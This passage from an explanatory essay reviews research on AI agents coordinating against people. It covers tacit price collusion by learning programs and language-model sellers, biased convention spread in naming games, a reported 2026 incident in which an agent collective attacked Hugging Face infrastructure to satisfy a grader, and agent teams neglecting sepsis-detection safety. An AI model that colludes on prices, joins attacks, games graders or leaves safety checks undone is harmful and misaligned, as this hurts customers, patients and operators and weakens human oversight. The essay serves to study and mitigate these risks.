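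Several of the proposals would deliberately slow the use of automated forces. Large forces might need approval from several officials before acting, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. The delay would give lawmakers time to reach their chamber during a coup, but it could also lead to the loss of lives or territory in a war with a faster enemy. Commanders would therefore have a respectable reason to remove it.

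## Do deployed AI systems coordinate against the people they serve?

The machines in these coup scenarios act together because somebody built them to obey, or to refuse, the same orders. On the fourth view, AI agents could also coordinate without anyone planning it. By late 2026 there was some evidence about whether they do, mostly from simulated markets and laboratory games, but also from a study of real petrol stations and one serious incident.

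Agents may act together against people's interests for different reasons. They may share a habit, such as charging high prices, without any of them enforcing it on the others. They may cooperate because this helps them finish a task. Or they may cooperate to escape human control, which is the revolt feared in the fourth view. Someone who saw only the result could easily confuse these reasons.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

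Suppose two shops on the same street each earn $10 a day by charging a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day. But if the other shop responds by cutting its price for the next three days, the first earns only $4 on each of those days. Over the four days it makes $27 instead of $40, so undercutting doesn't pay. The owners can keep prices high without an agreement, as long as each expects the other to respond this way.

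Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn the same lesson by themselves. They used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind Yang's software speculators. After charging price a when recent prices were s, a program updates Q(s, a), its estimate of the present and future profit from that choice:

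new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × (highest Q in the new situation)].

Here π is the profit that a program running one of the shops has just made, α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profit. If δ is zero, the program counts only the immediate $15 and undercuts. If δ is close to one, the low-profit days that follow a price cut gradually lower its estimate of what the cut is worth.

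The pricing programs usually settled on prices a little below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and prices then gradually recovered. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. Collusion weakened as more sellers joined but was still substantial with three or four.

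High prices alone would not have shown this. The computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had earlier found that programs with no memory of past rounds restricted output even more than programs with memory. Without memory, they could not punish anybody, so they may simply have failed to learn the best strategy.

The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 800 years to complete 300,000 rounds, although the programs began raising prices much earlier.

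The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations do not announce that they use it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. They used decisions by the brands' headquarters to separate the software's effect from local reasons for adopting it. Margins did not rise at stations with no competitors nearby. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In a 2020 working paper on the same market, Assad estimated the increase at 28% when both of two competing stations had adopted it.

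That pattern suggests the programs affected competition and didn't just set prices more skilfully, since a lone station would have benefited from skill too. But the software served the stations' owners, who earned more at drivers' expense. Pricing software can therefore coordinate against the public while doing what its owners want, which gives them little reason to complain.

### Language models raise prices much sooner

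Language models need no such training period, because their general training already includes some information about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. It received past prices and its own sales figures but not the demand formula, and it could not send messages. In 300 rounds, a tiny fraction of what the Q-learning programs needed, the agents reached prices well above the competitive level.

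The wording of the instructions affected how high the agents set prices. One version repeated that the agent should protect profits, while another pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each, both versions led to high prices, but the first led to much higher ones, with profits close to a monopolist's. Neither version mentioned cooperating with rivals, so a regulator reading them would have found nothing suspicious.

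Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. They rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the new plan. Agents running GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, also set high prices.

How far prices rise depends on the model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers for 200 rounds, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. Each seller earns about 0.08 per round if all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. Despite this incentive to undercut, four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist could make. Four copies of Gemini captured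 72%, and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, but customers did not benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

The way a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods. Every customer in such a market buys from the cheapest seller, and most standard learning programs end up charging little more than cost. Language-model agents that saw their rival's past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and set a range of prices for the next 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

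### Is anyone punishing the price-cutters?

Sellers may keep prices high out of habit, whereas a cartel needs some way to punish members who cheat. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other seller's next price in the copy with its next price in the original. If both had been charging 1.81 and one was forced down to 1.63, a rival that also dropped to 1.63 had matched the cut in full. A seller interested only in today's profit would typically lower its price by about a third to two-fifths of the cut, so only a larger response counted as punishment.

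Of nine language-model set-ups that received instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Many of the others followed fixed rules. Multiplying every amount of money by ten, which should not affect a sensible seller, changed the relative price level in six of seven cases. The agents' writing also did not reveal what they would do. Some openly available models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

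Tran and Yu also trained very small models against different opponents. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, while those trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. When each kind played against copies of itself, both typically charged about twice their costs and made the same profits. But the first kind did not respond to price cuts, so undercutting it was profitable. The second kind made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

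An observer could not have told these markets apart until a seller cut its price, just as an observer of a quiet dictatorship cannot tell how its citizens would respond to a protest. The result also weakens the earlier evidence of punishment from Fish and colleagues, which rested partly on the way prices followed one another. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent whose only objective was its current profit. It is well established that language models often charge too much, but not that they do so by punishing one another for price cuts.

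### How few agents can change a convention

Agents could also act together because a few of them win over the rest. Researchers study this with the naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random each choose a word from a list without consulting each other. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Nobody rewards the whole group for agreeing, and each agent remembers only its last few encounters.

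In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language-model agents, usually 24 at a time, play the game. The instructions did not mention a group, but the agents soon all used the same word, even in populations of 200. The researchers then introduced a committed minority that always used a different word. With one Llama model, a minority of 2% (one agent in a population of 48) converted everyone else. With an older Llama model, the committed group had to reach 67% of the population.

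Neither letter carried an advantage, but the agents did not treat them equally. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 85% of the time, but the agent chose it only 45% of the time. Biases like this hardly show in a single agent's first choice, but they build up as agents respond to one another.

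Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found an extreme case in a population of agents based on a DeepSeek model. A committed 3% of the agents could move everyone from one word to another, but moving everyone back took a committed group of more than 63%.

A simplified rule shows how this can happen. Suppose each agent remembers its last three partners and uses the strong word if any of them did, and otherwise the weak word. If everyone uses the weak word and then 3% switch permanently to the strong one, about 9% of the other agents will meet at least one of them in three encounters. The strong word's share then rises from 3% to 11%, 33%, 70% and 97% in successive rounds.

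Now suppose everybody uses the strong word and a share p is committed to the weak one. If y is the weak word's total share, its share in the next round is

p + (1 − p)y³.

With p at 60%, this stalls when the weak word reaches about 82%. It reaches 100% only if p is at least two-thirds. The same agents are therefore very easy to move in one direction and very hard to move in the other, although both words earn the same reward. Real agents respond less mechanically, but the asymmetry has the same source.

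A group that resists a direct change may still accept an indirect one. Suppose moving from A to B takes a committed minority of 40%, while moving from A to C takes 15% and from C to B takes 20%. A committed 20% could move the population to B by promoting C first. Flint and colleagues found routes like this, including some to words that no committed group could have established directly. But in fewer than 10% of the two-step routes, the two minorities added up to less than the direct route required.

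Sometimes the population did not have to settle on the third word, C. In one case, promoting C briefly unsettled the old convention, and a committed minority of 14% could then complete a change that otherwise required 17%. If the minority promoted C for too long, the population got stuck on it.

These percentages describe how arbitrary words spread, and are weak evidence about disobedience. Flint and colleagues used small models that were already old by late 2026, and calculated the thresholds with equations for very large populations in which every agent ran the same model. Most importantly, the agents had no reason to prefer one word over another, whereas developers train agents to prefer following instructions to ignoring them.

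Group size may also limit agents' ability to agree. When agents aren't rewarded for agreeing, the majority influences each of them less as the group grows, until consensus becomes practically impossible. But the largest group that can still agree grows exponentially with the models' language ability, and for the most advanced models it exceeds the size of a typical informal human group. This limit is therefore likely to protect people less as models improve.

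### An insurgency without a cause

In July 2026 a collective of AI agents attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They left a record of more than 70,000 messages in which agents recruited others to join them.

Duarte (2026) asks in *AI Insurgencies?* whether this collective resembled a guerrilla group. The answer depends on the definition. American military doctrine defines an insurgency by its aim of seizing or challenging political control of a region. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin define it by its method, irregular war fought by small, lightly armed bands. Che Guevara described guerrillas as the vanguard of a people.

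Duarte compared these ideas with 98 messages that investigators had quoted. The ideas fitted the agents well in some ways, since the agents gave themselves names, decided who belonged, followed leaders, and recruited and sacrificed members, and some deserted. But the agents had no positions of authority that would outlast whoever held them, and deserters had nowhere outside to go.

More importantly, the collective had no cause of its own, because its aim came from the grader, the system that evaluated the agents' work. The agents also didn't claim to act for anyone but themselves. Duarte accepts that real insurgencies often have little popular support, so a weak following would not have ruled out calling the collective an insurgency. But it had no constituency at all and its cause was borrowed, so the label doesn't fit, even though its methods were those of an insurgency.

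This conclusion rests on a small and possibly skewed sample. The research organisation METR had the transcripts read by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, which tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing. Duarte also thinks the answer could change without agents becoming more intelligent, if a vanguard of them came to treat other agents as its people and accepted losing individual copies so that the model could survive.

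Even though the agents were not fighting for a cause, the incident is more alarming than the pricing experiments, because they organised themselves and divided up roles rather than merely sharing a habit. It is the clearest case here of agents cooperating on a harmful task. But agents that cooperate to satisfy a grader have a reason to stop when the grader stops rewarding them, which agents that wanted to be free of human control would not have. None of this evidence shows agents hiding such a wish and waiting for others to reveal theirs, as they do in Hatz's model. The markets and naming games could hardly have shown this, because the agents in them had no human control to resist.

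### Would a mixture of models be safer?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal can fail to cooperate (miscoordination), agents with different goals can fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents can cooperate where people want them to compete (collusion). A remedy for one failure may do nothing for another, or make it worse. For example, easier communication between agents may reduce miscoordination but increase collusion.

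Hammond and colleagues list similarity among agents as a source of simultaneous failures, so an obvious precaution is to use different models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of difference between sellers, mostly using versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents that value long-run profit | 22% |
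| One of the two values only short-run profit | 10% |
| One of the two sees less market data | 7% |
| One of the two is a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One of the two runs a smaller model | 21% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the sellers had different goals, information or learning methods, but differences in model size had little effect. The larger model led in setting a high price, and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers reduced collusion only once there were enough of them, and three sellers charged higher prices than two.

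Lee's mixed markets were not reliably cheaper either. Mixtures that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined. Mixtures that included Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, were less collusive. Only the mixture with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini gained little from leading, because the other sellers priced slightly below it and took more of the profit. A regulator who pursued the seller that raised prices first would therefore often miss the one that benefited most.

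Using a variety of models can also affect conventions in unexpected ways. Flint and colleagues warn that changing the models in a population could make new conventions possible. Mixing models is still sensible where people fear that identical agents will all fail together, but they need to test the particular mixture.

### Limits on communication and outside enforcement

Blocking messages between agents would not have prevented any of this price collusion, because the sellers never exchanged messages and communicated, if at all, through prices. Restricting what agents can see may work better. Prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one seller had less data, and the agents that Bichler and colleagues gave only summaries moved towards competition. But prices are hard to hide from sellers, because customers need to see them and a seller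 can usually look at whatever its customers see.

Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested remedies for collusion in simulated markets where companies choose how much to produce. Lee reports that an outside enforcement system reduced collusion, while a prohibition in the agents' instructions did not. But somebody has to run such a system, and a government that did could also use it against agents working for its opponents.

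### When every agent leaves safety to the others

Agents can also harm people by coordinating too little. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

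With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models, and much smaller with two less capable ones. But more capable models do not always make worse teams. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points.

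The agents were not plotting against the patients. Each tended to stick to its own part of the program, so often none of them tested the whole program. Agents that did notice a problem were more likely to ignore it or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task.

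Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective measures were making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any agent's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The safety lead seemed to help by getting the team to test and fix the software, while the written requirements seemed to make each agent more cautious about its own part. Together, the two measures brought most teams close to the standard of a single agent, although one model's news recommender still fell 8 points short.

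Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and all the agents in a team ran the same one. This is reasonable when the danger is neglect, because a single agent working alone already behaves well and the safety lead only has to restore that behaviour. It would be a much weaker safeguard against agents cooperating to escape control, because the safety lead would be another copy of the model under suspicion, with authority to change everything the others had built.
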